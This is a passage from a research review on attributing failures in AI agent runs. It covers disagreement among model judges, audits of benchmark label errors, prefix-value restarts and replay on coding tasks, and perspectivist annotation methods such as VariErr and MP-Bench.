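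Rhodes argues that these conditions are not truly ambiguous, because the models gave firm, opposite answers, disagreed mainly on the borderline conditions, and sometimes reversed their answers when the wording changed. If the conditions were truly ambiguous, the models should all have expressed uncertainty, spread it evenly over the material, and given the same answers after rewording.

The models' firmness is weak evidence, because the instructions made each one choose between two labels without hedging, so any disagreement would have looked confident. People can also be confident about ambiguous cases, as the three readers of the hotel run may well be.

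The models disagreed mainly about the middle cases, which is also consistent with ambiguity, because a vague term normally has clear cases on either side and disputed ones between them. The pattern of disagreement suggests that the models applied different standards to much the same ordering of cases. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 conditions as checkable by code, and Llama classified 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41. Two careful people could produce this result if one were stricter about what code can check.

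The reversals are better evidence of a model problem. When Rhodes put neutral wording around the conditions, Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of the disputed ones and 5% of the undisputed ones. GPT-4o changed its answer on 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the undisputed ones. However, Claude Sonnet was almost as unstable on undisputed conditions (10%) as on disputed ones (13%), and Llama was more so. A reversal also shows only that the model's answer is unstable, not that the case has a right answer.

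Rhodes also tested whether vague instructions caused the disagreement, and decided in advance that a drop of more than five percentage points in disputed cases would support this. With more detailed instructions and worked examples, the share of disputed cases fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. By that standard, vague instructions caused much of the disagreement. But on the 71 conditions where the models newly agreed, they were right only 57.7% of the time, while always answering "code can check this" would have been right 74.6% of the time. Replacing the worked examples with eight equally correct ones raised the accuracy to 75.9%. Clearer instructions can apparently make models agree without making them right, although a language model supplied the answers Rhodes used to measure accuracy here.

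The study's example of models failing together depends on a labelling choice. Of 73 rules for a credit agent, the four models agreed that code could check 41, and according to the reference labels they were wrong about seven of these. But 20 of the 24 rules labelled as needing judgement were originally labelled "both". Counting those 20 as checkable would leave at most four errors and raise the models' accuracy on the 41 rules from 83% to at least 90%. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect ambiguous labels.

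Rhodes accepts that some conditions have no right answer. Finding out how many would require several people to label the same conditions independently. Rhodes had one person label 53 FINRA rules, which can't show how often people disagree. The prediction about hedging would also be easy to test in failure attribution. Researchers could let judges divide their confidence among several steps and check whether they do so on the runs where annotators disagree.

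### Can consistent labels rule out noise?

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of limit by having 14 models apply 1,270 criteria to pieces of text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. They compared each model's labels with the consensus of the other models. For most criteria, agreement either kept rising with model capability or reached the level that models achieve on simple rules a program can check. For 65 criteria, agreement levelled off below that level.

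To test whether noisy labels caused these plateaus, Spangher and colleagues measured how consistently each model labelled the same text under four versions of the prompt. Reliability was 0.95 for the 65 criteria, about the same as for the rest. They also considered whether the strongest models agreed with one another but not with a consensus that weaker models dominated. The three strongest models agreed with one another less on these criteria (a correlation of 0.22) than on the others (about 0.35). Spangher and colleagues concluded that neither unreliable labels nor the consensus had caused the plateaus.

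These checks make random noise an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out ambiguity. If each strong model interprets a vague criterion in its own stable way, it will agree with itself and disagree with the others, which is what Spangher and colleagues found. A closely related explanation, which they list as untested, is that the right label may depend on whose point of view the judge should take.

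The plateaus are also uncertain. The team found 92 plateaus using one half of the texts and 41 using the other, and only 15 of the original 65 appeared in both.

When models are scored against the consensus of other models' answers, a plateau can continue even after models improve. With GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, none of the 65 criteria that had levelled off rose above the threshold, but only one of 65 comparison criteria that had not levelled off did, so the result is weak evidence of a limit. On the rules that a program can verify, GPT-5.6 was more accurate than the best of the original models (0.93 against 0.86), yet it agreed less with the consensus than the three strongest of them did (0.58 against 0.67).

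Two other checks in the study better distinguish ambiguity from model limits. For one, Spangher and colleagues searched for published measurements of how well people agree on each criterion and found them for 37 of the 65. People agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of those 37, but agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 other criteria with a measurement. If ambiguity were the main cause of the models' plateaus, the plateaus should have coincided with human disagreement, but they did not. The comparison is rough because many of the published studies measured something only loosely similar, and the high agreement came mostly from trained people with detailed instructions.

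The team also gave a model longer published pieces. Many of the 65 criteria concerned humour, and some were about things that a short Reddit joke can't show, such as a comic persona kept up over many pieces. With the longer pieces, a second model could reconstruct the first model's labelling rule better for 15 of the 17 humour criteria where the results could be compared. The criteria used for comparison showed no average gain. At least part of this apparent limit came from missing information, much as judges of failed runs do worse without the agents' inputs.

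### Audits of failed cases

Several teams outside failure attribution have checked whether models failed cases because of errors in the benchmark. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELT-Bench-Verified* for a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced output for 81 tasks but failed them because 660 columns of data did not match the expected values. Another model diagnosed every mismatch, and a data engineer checked each diagnosis.

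They attributed 33.0% of the mismatched columns to the benchmark and 67.0% to the agent. The benchmark's share is much higher when counted by task, because one bad column is enough to affect a whole task. Of the 81 tasks, 82.7% had at least one benchmark fault, but only 14.8% had benchmark faults alone. The other 17.3% had only agent errors. Correcting the benchmark raised the agent's score from 46 to 66 of 203 data tables, eliminating about 13% of its 157 failures.

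Most of the benchmark faults came from a scoring program that rejected equivalent answers, such as a growth rate of 0.0441 when the expected answer was 4.41%. Another 32 columns had descriptions that could be read in several ways. For example, "the 2010 season" in football could mean 2009/10 or 2010/11. Zanoli and colleagues left these in to test how agents handle unclear requests.

The remaining 30 columns looked like clear label errors, since no reasonable query reproduced the expected values. One column defined the "most influential" users as those with a reputation score of exactly 995, which excluded users with scores above 87,000. Zanoli and colleagues asked three engineers to work out the right values independently. On average, two engineers agreed with each other on only 57.8% of the columns, and an engineer agreed with the auditing model's correction on 36.7%. The team removed all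 30 columns after finding that a wrong label may have no single correct replacement.

A second agent had passed 41 tables on the original benchmark, five fewer than the first. After the label corrections, both agents passed 66 tables, but each still failed some that the other passed.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents use websites and desktop software. They judged that 16 runs had actually succeeded and seven tasks were broken, including one that asked for the battery level of a machine with no battery data. The agent had really failed in 122 runs (81.3%), and the evidence was unclear in the other five. In 36 of the real failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, in one case clicking the same link 27 times.

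The audit also required judgement. On the 104 runs that two groups of people reviewed, one group rejected 13.5% of the failure verdicts and the other 20.2%. Two models that reviewed the same runs rejected 13.5% and 7.7%. Without screenshots, the models found about half as many wrongly failed runs. An auditor with an incomplete record of the runs may therefore conclude that a benchmark is sound because the evidence against it is missing.

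OpenAI found a much larger share of faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by automated tests. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently, and in early 2026 OpenAI reported serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI had already paid developers to screen these tasks in 2024, and they evidently missed many faults.

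In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues proposed "platinum" benchmarks, which are older benchmarks rechecked to remove wrong and ambiguous questions. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they reviewed 219 questions on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They removed 110, corrected the answers to 10 and confirmed the other 99.

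| Audit | What the auditors checked | Benchmark at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanoli and colleagues | 660 mismatched columns | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 failed runs | 15.3% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI | 138 tasks o3 often failed | 59.4% | Up to 40.6% |
| Vendrow and colleagues | 219 questions some model missed | 54.8% | 45.2% |

The shares aren't directly comparable because each team chose its cases differently. Shares should also be higher on benchmarks that models have nearly solved, since few real mistakes remain. Models had nearly solved GSM8K, for example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B each made 45 errors on the original questions, but 2 and 17 on the corrected platinum version. Bad labels had hidden the difference between the two models. Failure-attribution judges still miss about half the labels or more on most benchmarks, so many of their errors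 would probably remain after similar corrections.

### What an audit of failures misses

An auditor who checks only a model's failures can find answers that the benchmark wrongly rejected, but not answers that it wrongly accepted, so the resulting corrections can only raise the model's score.

Suppose a judge names the right step in 50 of 100 failed runs, and 10 of the runs have wrong labels. The judge is right on 45 of the 90 runs with correct labels. On the other 10, it names the right step five times, the annotators' wrong step twice, and some other wrong step three times. Its recorded score is 47 instead of 50, because five right answers are marked wrong and two wrong answers are marked right.

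Auditing only the 53 recorded failures would find eight wrong labels and raise the score to 52. A full audit would also find the two undeserved points and bring the score back to 50. Auditing only the failures would also overstate how common bad labels are, because 15% of the failed runs have one, compared with 10% of all runs.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often the benchmarks passed agents that had failed. Zanoli and colleagues had people check 15 of the 1,572 columns that the original scoring program had accepted, and found no mistakes. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of wrongly accepted columns could still be as high as about 18%.

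Checking only one model's failures can also favour that model, because nobody reviews the labels that only other models missed. This doesn't seem to have happened with ELT-Bench, where the first agent gained 9.9 percentage points from the corrections and the second gained 12.3.

In failure attribution, the wrong labels most likely to go unnoticed are those where annotators and judges made the same mistake. The judges' answers match these labels, so an auditor who reads only the mismatches will never see those runs.

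## Does a failed run have one decisive step?

Rerunning an agent might expose a mistake that every reader of its log makes, which more reading will not do. Researchers must first decide what the rerun should show, and benchmarks differ on this.

### Three definitions

Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. In the hotel example, that is the searcher's step, or the planner's if a vague instruction counts as a mistake.

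For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues label the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the mistake is not yet decisive, and they label the step where that agent misses it. In the hotel run, this is the checker's approval at step 3, if checking the figures was its job.

For LongRCA, Zhang and colleagues label the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which nobody repairs before the run ends. They label the instruction if it already contains the error and the recipient carries it out, but the recipient's step if the recipient adds an error of its own. They never move the label to a later check that misses the error. The planner did not say that the nightly rate was the total, so the label goes on the searcher's step.

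| Benchmark | Step it labels | In the hotel run |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest mistake whose correction rescues the run | Searcher (2), or planner (1) if vagueness is a mistake |
| TraceElephant | Point where failure becomes inevitable | Checker (3) |
| LongRCA | Earliest decisive error that nobody repairs | Searcher (2) |

A judge that always looked for the original error would therefore lose points on TraceElephant for answers that LongRCA would accept.

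The Who&When and LongRCA rules can also conflict. Suppose the writer also gives the price in the wrong currency, and would do so again in a rerun. Correcting the searcher's total at step 2 would then no longer make the run succeed. The Who&When label would move to step 4, the earliest step where a single correction works, because the writer could fix both errors there. LongRCA's label would still be step 2.

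Chen and colleagues give their definition both formally and in words, and the two versions can pick out different steps. In the formal version, failure is inevitable only when every feasible continuation fails. After the checker's approval, the writer could still notice that $140 pays for one night, so the formal version picks out step 4 and the version in words picks out step 3. Language models' output is partly random, so almost any continuation is possible. A usable definition therefore has to specify how unlikely success must be before failure counts as inevitable.

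### Rerunning from the middle

In counterfactual replay, a researcher restores the agent's message history and surroundings, such as its files or database, as they were at some step. The same agent then continues, with or without a change, and an automatic check shows whether the new run succeeds. A single rerun is weak evidence because the agent may act differently each time.

Naagarajan and Streif used replay to check whether any action had made the goal unreachable, even for a perfect agent. Their set of customer-service runs, SILENT-Bench, includes the correct actions for every task. In each failed run, they looked for the first database change after which those actions could no longer produce the right result. They confirmed such a step in 66 of 596 failures (11%), all by the model Llama 3.1 8B.

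The share varies too much to treat 11% as typical of agents. It was 36% for the airline tasks in this set and 2% for the retail tasks. On a smaller set of airline failures, it ranged from 35% for Llama 3.1 8B to zero for Mistral 24B. On telecom tasks from a newer benchmark, it was 87% for GPT-4.1.

This test is also very strict. In the hotel run, a perfect writer could have looked up the price again, so nothing before step 4 made the right answer impossible. A real writer would seldom do that, so finding where a real team lost the task requires measuring how often that team recovers.

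### Prefix values

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure this by restarting the agent many times from different points in its own failed run. Write h_t for the history after t steps. Its prefix value is

V(h_t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from h_t with its remaining steps

At the start, V(h_0) is the agent's usual success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, the value is 0. The drop at step t, and that step's share of responsibility, are

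Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

ρ_t = Δ_t / V(h_0)

The drops add up to V(h_0), so the shares add up to 100%. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The point of no return is the earliest step after which Shen and colleagues are 95% confident, at each later point they measure, that the value is below 15%.

Here is how this might look for the hotel team, with invented figures:

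| After | Chance of success | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | | |
| Planner's vague instruction | 60% | 20 points | 25% |
| Searcher's false total | 24% | 36 points | 45% |
| Checker's approval | 4% | 20 points | 25% |
| Writer's answer | 0% | 4 points | 5% |

The decisive step is the searcher's, and the point of no return is the checker's approval. Two of the competing labels therefore mark different features of the same curve, and each step accounts for less than half of the loss.

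The shares also depend on how good the other agents are. Suppose the checker usually catches wrong totals. The chance of success might then be 76% after the planner's instruction, 68% after the searcher's mistake, and 4% after the approval. The checker's share is now 80% and the searcher's is 10%, although the searcher made the same mistake. Prefix values measure how much a step lowered this team's chance of success, which can be very different from how bad the action was.

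### Forty-seven failed coding runs

Shen and colleagues applied the method to software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They ran 150 tasks eight times each and kept the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times. They excluded the rest because the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on them, so a failed run would show little about where it went wrong.

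To restore a run, they repeated its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and compared the output and changed files with the record. They ignored expected differences such as timestamps and discarded any run with other mismatches. This removed about a quarter of the runs, often because a command printed random values. The study ended up with 47 failed runs.

They restarted each run eight times from points five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate fell sharply between two points, they restarted from steps in between to locate the drop more precisely, then restarted up to 32 times on either side of the largest drop. This took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, or 15,576 in total.

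In 17 of the 47 runs, which Shen and colleagues call cliffs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was more gradual, and they call this erosion. In one of these runs, the agent's success rate fell from six in eight to almost zero over about twenty steps while it pursued a mistaken idea about the bug. Anyone asked to name the one decisive step in such a run has to choose among several modest losses.

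Even hundreds of restarts don't reliably locate the decisive step. When Shen and colleagues simulated the procedure on their measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop in value 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. The point of no return is more stable because it depends on the value staying low, not on which drop is largest.

### What the judges marked

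Four OpenAI models read the 47 failed runs, mixed with ten successful ones, and for each run named the earliest error or answered that there was none. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs. Among pairs of more distinct models, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, but on only 21 runs.

GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 runs, but that count includes runs where both answered "no mistake". They named the same step in only eight of the 47 failed runs, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 11. Some of the disagreement comes from judges changing their own answers. When each judge read 20 runs three times, o3 gave the same answer all three times on five of them, GPT-5.5 on six and GPT-6 Astra on 19.

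The judges' answers also fit the measured curves poorly. On the failed runs, the four judges gave 188 answers, and 162 of them named a step. In 107 of those 162 (66%), the measured chance of success did not fall at the named step. Only seven named the decisive step, while 67 named an earlier step and 88 a later one, including 43 that named a step after the point of no return.

These figures make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. Shen and colleagues usually made 16 restarts on either side of a labelled step, which is too few to detect a small loss. If a step lowered the chance of success from 50% to 45%, the measurements would show no drop about 46% of the time. Repeating the measurement can also pick out a different decisive step. Simulated repeats came within three steps of the original 47% of the time, compared with 15 of the 47 runs (32%) for each of the two GPT-6 judges. The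 older judges were much further off, with GPT-5.5 coming that close in about five runs and o3 in two.

One run shows why a careful reader might miss the drop. The agent had to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After step 5, where it read the relevant code, nine of 32 restarts succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different part of the code because it thought the spacing must be handled there, and none of 32 restarts after that step succeeded. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked a passing test at step 49.

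The judges' instructions defined an error as something "wrong given the evidence available to the agent at that point". A search that turns out to lead nowhere may not meet that definition, even if the agent never recovers from it. A judge could follow the instructions correctly and still miss the drop.

An annotator with a background in software engineering had similar difficulty. The annotator read 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones without knowing the outcomes, found no mistake in seven of the failed runs, and marked a mistake in one successful run. Of the 23 steps marked in failed runs, two were at the decisive drop, three were before it and 18 were after it. Restart measurements were available for ten of these steps, and the chance of success did not fall at five of those ten.

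If the only problem were a weakness that models share, a human reader should have found the drops more easily. The annotator's similar result suggests that part of the cause is the difference between looking for a visible mistake and measuring a fall in the chance of success. This is weak evidence because it comes from one annotator and 23 labels, and it cannot show how often people would agree with one another. The annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, which read the runs in the same format, gave the same answer on 15 of the 30 failures, including six where both answered "no mistake".

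### Restarting the agent

A developer could use prefix values to decide when an agent should abandon an attempt and start again. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step where a fresh attempt, limited to the number of steps remaining, is at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They estimated from the curves that restarting there would raise average success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it to between 36% and 41%.

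Most of that contrast comes from the calculation's assumption that a system using measured values would never restart a run that was going to succeed. The calculation does not assume this for the judges. The GPT-6 judges had each flagged eight of the ten successful runs, so restarting at their labels discards many successes. On the failed runs alone, restarting at a GPT-6 judge's label would succeed 32% of the time, compared with 29% for the measured restart point. The judges' losses came from false alarms, which better placement of the labels on failed runs would not have prevented.

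Shen and colleagues also tested actual restarts. For each of the 30 runs with a restart point, they made eight fresh attempts with the remaining steps. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was the beginning, where restarting and continuing are the same. Fresh attempts there succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, restarting succeeded 49% of the time, against an estimated 25% for continuing, so it helped a great deal once the agent had gone wrong. No runs were restarted at the judges' labels, so the labels' disadvantage remains an estimate.

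The limit of 100 steps per run also affects the curves, because a late restart leaves the agent few steps to finish. Nearly a third of the continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent a fresh 100 steps in ten runs, the decisive step moved later in four of them. A second, weaker agent reached the limit even more often, but the judges' labels fitted its curves about as badly as they fitted the first agent's. For the second agent, 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

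### Several repairs for one failure

Prefix values show where an agent's chances of success fell, but not what would have prevented the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests possible fixes directly. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark restores the run to just before that step, carries out the new action and has the original agent continue from there five separate times.

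Some of these reruns would succeed anyway. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They therefore use a placebo, replaying the original action at the same step that the model chose:

repair score = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The replacement action cannot carry a written hint to the agent, because the benchmark removes or shortens free text.

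Researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop, keeping only failures that the agent rarely recovered from on its own. Scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Repairs at different steps could often rescue the same run, as Ma and colleagues had also found with DoVer. The average repair score was 48.1 points when a model chose the step that most other models chose, and still 30.5 when it chose a different one. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Nine models corrected the email to the customer at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two others went back to step 34 and made the agent look up a particular order.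 Three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. A benchmark with one reference label would have counted one of these repairs as wrong.

At the other extreme, five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Some of these may contain several independent mistakes, in which case no single early correction would be enough.

Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often each chose the step most popular among the others. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on this measure but eighth on repair score, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43 across all 13 models. Canale and Soulis conclude that agreeing on where a run went wrong is different from being able to fix it. The distinction is sound, but the rankings are weak evidence for it because much of the mismatch could be noise. The repair ranking has a split-half reliability of 0.47, so the models rank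 quite differently on different halves of the failures.

The best place to intervene can also depend on what the person or model intervening knows. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it saw each failed run in full, but 30.6 when it watched the same runs as they happened and could intervene only once. In 40% of the runs, it intervened at an earlier step than the one it chose with hindsight.

### Checking that the replay is faithful

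A rerun is good evidence only if the restored state behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose two requirements for claiming that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Researchers should continue the same agent from a restored state with only that part of the history changed, or use a method already validated against such tests. They should also report how closely an unchanged restored run matches the original.

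Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows how a replay can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then had a fixed script continue from each state. Continuations from restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the random number generator's position. Once they restored that too, all 24 matched.

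The final outcome was the same in every case, and no language model took part, so the experiment does not show that such errors distort results for real agents. Prefix values should also be less sensitive to this problem because they average over many random continuations. The restored state only has to give the same chance of success, without reproducing every random event. Shen and colleagues checked this in five runs by restarting from the beginning, and the success rates were statistically consistent with the agent's usual ones. With eight restarts per run, the check could have detected only a large discrepancy.

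Many environments cannot be restored this well. Who&When's tasks require searching the web, where pages change and not all earlier versions are available. So replay is easiest for agents that work in a contained environment, such as a code repository or a test database.

A perfect replay would not settle who was at fault. A hotel checker told to correct only spelling would not be to blame, even if the run could not be rescued after its approval. Canale and Soulis accept that explaining why agents fail requires attribution labels as well as repairs, and suggest collecting both for the same runs. For the hotel team, the labels might assign the error to the searcher while the replays show that a better checker would rescue more runs.

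## When is disagreement information rather than noise?

When annotators blame different steps of the same failed run, each may have found a step whose correction would have made the run succeed, or one of them may have misread the log by skimming it. Researchers who label language data have faced this problem for more than twenty years, and many no longer try to remove all disagreement. Perspectivism is the view that some disagreement carries information about the case and belongs in the dataset. Applying this view to failure attribution requires distinguishing informative disagreement from ordinary mistakes.

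### The case for keeping disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expressed. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with severe kidney failure, to nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some chose "side effect" and others chose "cause", and even experts could not reliably tell these relations apart in sentences. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement can show how clear a sentence is.

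They also reject the belief that more detailed guidelines produce better labels. Detailed rules raise agreement but can make annotators give answers they don't believe. Under one set of guidelines, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counted as saying she was located there. The default label Li and colleagues used for ambiguous steps may hide disagreement in a similar way.

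In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) trace disagreement to the annotator, the item and the circumstances. Readers of the hotel run might differ because one expects more of checkers than another, because the planner's instruction is vague, or because one reader was tired. Only the tired reader's answer is plain noise. Basile and colleagues oppose dropping disputed items from tests, since scores would improve only because the hard part of the task was gone.

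In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the competing answers cannot all be right. Plank calls plausible differences "human label variation" and reserves "error" for mistakes such as attention slips, but says that telling the two apart is an open challenge. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, go further and call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

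*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) calls an approach weakly perspectivist if it gathers several opinions and then reduces them to one label, and strongly perspectivist if it keeps them all for training or evaluation. Who&When and TraceElephant are weakly perspectivist by this definition, because their annotators discussed uncertain cases before settling on one answer.

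Much of this research concerns subjective questions, such as whether a comment is hateful or, in the DICES dataset, whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Cabitza and colleagues argue that it also applies to technical work. In one radiology study they cite, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time.

Whether variation is welcome also depends on what the labels are for. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* distinguishes prescriptive annotation, where everyone applies one stated standard, from descriptive annotation, where annotators are invited to use their own. Most failure-attribution benchmarks are prescriptive, because they define the responsible step in advance. If two annotators apply the same definition differently, the definition may need repair, and keeping both answers would not fix it.

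### Disagreement that survives a larger panel

With only three annotators, it is hard to tell a mistake from a second reasonable answer. Suppose an item has one clear answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong 5% of the time. Exactly one of the three would dissent on about 14% of such items. With 100 annotators, about five would dissent, and 30 dissenters would be almost impossible. Occasional mistakes therefore don't explain a second answer that stays popular in a large panel.

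Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) ran this kind of test on natural language inference, the SNLI task of judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Fifty people labelled each of nearly 500 sentence pairs. According to Plank, at least 20% of the data showed plausible variation. In a keynote talk, Plank (2022) stressed that some answer distributions had more than one peak, which random errors around one shared judgement would not normally produce.

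ChaosNLI, a later dataset, contains 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which the original annotators had not agreed well. People still disagreed on most of them. This is unsurprising because the items were chosen for low agreement, but it shows that the original splits were not just due to which annotators were asked.

Adding annotators cannot rule out a mistake that many people make. If 30 of 100 annotators misread the same word, their answers form a stable minority that looks exactly like a second valid reading. Telling the two apart requires asking those annotators why they chose their answers.

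### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this with 500 items from ChaosNLI. Four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. After a break of at least a month, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names.

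Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accept their own explanation for it. If at least one does, the label remains valid, even if the same item has another valid label.

In one item, the first sentence says that preprints for newspapers might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On second reading, that annotator rejected this explanation, apparently after noticing that a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, the label counted as an error, leaving only "neutral".

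The checks removed many labels but far from all the variation:

| Labels kept | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author still accepted the reason | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reason most other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

In 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), the annotators themselves later judged at least one label to be an error. Errors and real variation were therefore mixed, often in the same item. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, since these items came from a set chosen for disagreement.

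The rise in alpha to 0.69 is partly automatic, because removing answers that most peers reject leaves less disagreement. Self-checking is also unreliable in some cases, since an annotator may abandon a defensible answer after seeing that the others preferred a different one, or stand by a mistake both times. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) goes beyond this simple rule and uses the repeated judgements to estimate statistically how consistent annotators are with themselves and with one another.

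Counting votes is a poor substitute for this second round. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all the labels by how likely they were to be errors and scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the errors come near the top. Random order scored 14.7. Ranking labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them scored 32.5, and ranking them by how few peers had accepted their explanations scored 46.5. Unpopular labels were more likely to be errors, but many had valid reasons behind them.

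For failure attribution, annotators would write down why they blamed a step, then return weeks later to judge all the reasons given for that run. In VariErr, the second round took about 15 hours per person, compared with 26 for the first. Returning to a long agent log would probably take longer, because annotators would have to find the relevant steps again to judge each reason.

### Scoring a distribution of answers

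If a benchmark keeps several answers per item, ordinary accuracy no longer works as a score. One alternative is to score predictions against a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting such labels, the third in a series called Learning with Disagreements. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. The natural language inference dataset consisted of the first-round labels from VariErr.

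Earlier editions had used cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities fit the observed answers, but it had shown some counterintuitive properties. The organisers replaced it with two distances. For unordered answers, they used the Manhattan distance, where t_j is the share of people who gave answer j and p_j is the predicted share:

distance = Σ_j |p_j − t_j|

For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. For both measures, 0 is a perfect prediction.

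Suppose again that 60% of annotators blame the hotel searcher (step 2), 30% the planner (step 1) and 10% the checker (step 3).

| Judge's prediction | Manhattan | Wasserstein, by step number |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher 50%, planner 40%, checker 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Searcher 100% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Planner 100% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Writer 100% (step 4) | 2.0 | 2.2 |

For the second row, the Manhattan distance is |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.1| = 0.8. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4, because 30% of the answers have to move one step earlier and 10% one step later. If the reference label were the searcher, the first two judges would have the same accuracy, although only the first predicted the disagreement.

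The Manhattan distance is easier to defend for failure attribution. Neighbouring steps often belong to different agents, so a small difference in step number can mean a completely different diagnosis. The Wasserstein distance also has no fixed maximum, so one bad guess on a log of 130 steps could count for more than dozens of bad guesses on short logs.

The teams could predict disagreement to some extent. On irony, the best system had an average Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data. In a second task, the teams predicted how each annotator had labelled the items. On irony, which had 506 annotators, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. On the VariErr data, which had only four annotators, the error rates were 12.4% and 34.5%.

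The best systems on VariErr also used the annotators' explanations, which may have made the task easier than predicting their answers from the sentences alone. Every annotator in the tests also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether a system could predict a new person's answers. A developer who wants to know how a colleague would read a failed run needs a system that can do this.

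### MP-Bench

MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, brought strong perspectivism to failure attribution by never requiring annotators to agree on an answer. It contains 289 runs by the same two kinds of system as Who&When, on tasks from the same two collections. Magentic-One produced 169 of the runs, averaging 33 steps each, and teams assembled by CaptainAgent produced the other 120, averaging eight.

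Three people with at least five years of experience in AI development read every run. In and colleagues had recruited them through a freelancing site, interviewed them and tested them on sample logs. Each annotator marked every step as correct or incorrect, explained each mistake and described what the agent should have done. They worked independently and received no guidance on which strategy to treat as right. The labelling took about 346 hours in total.

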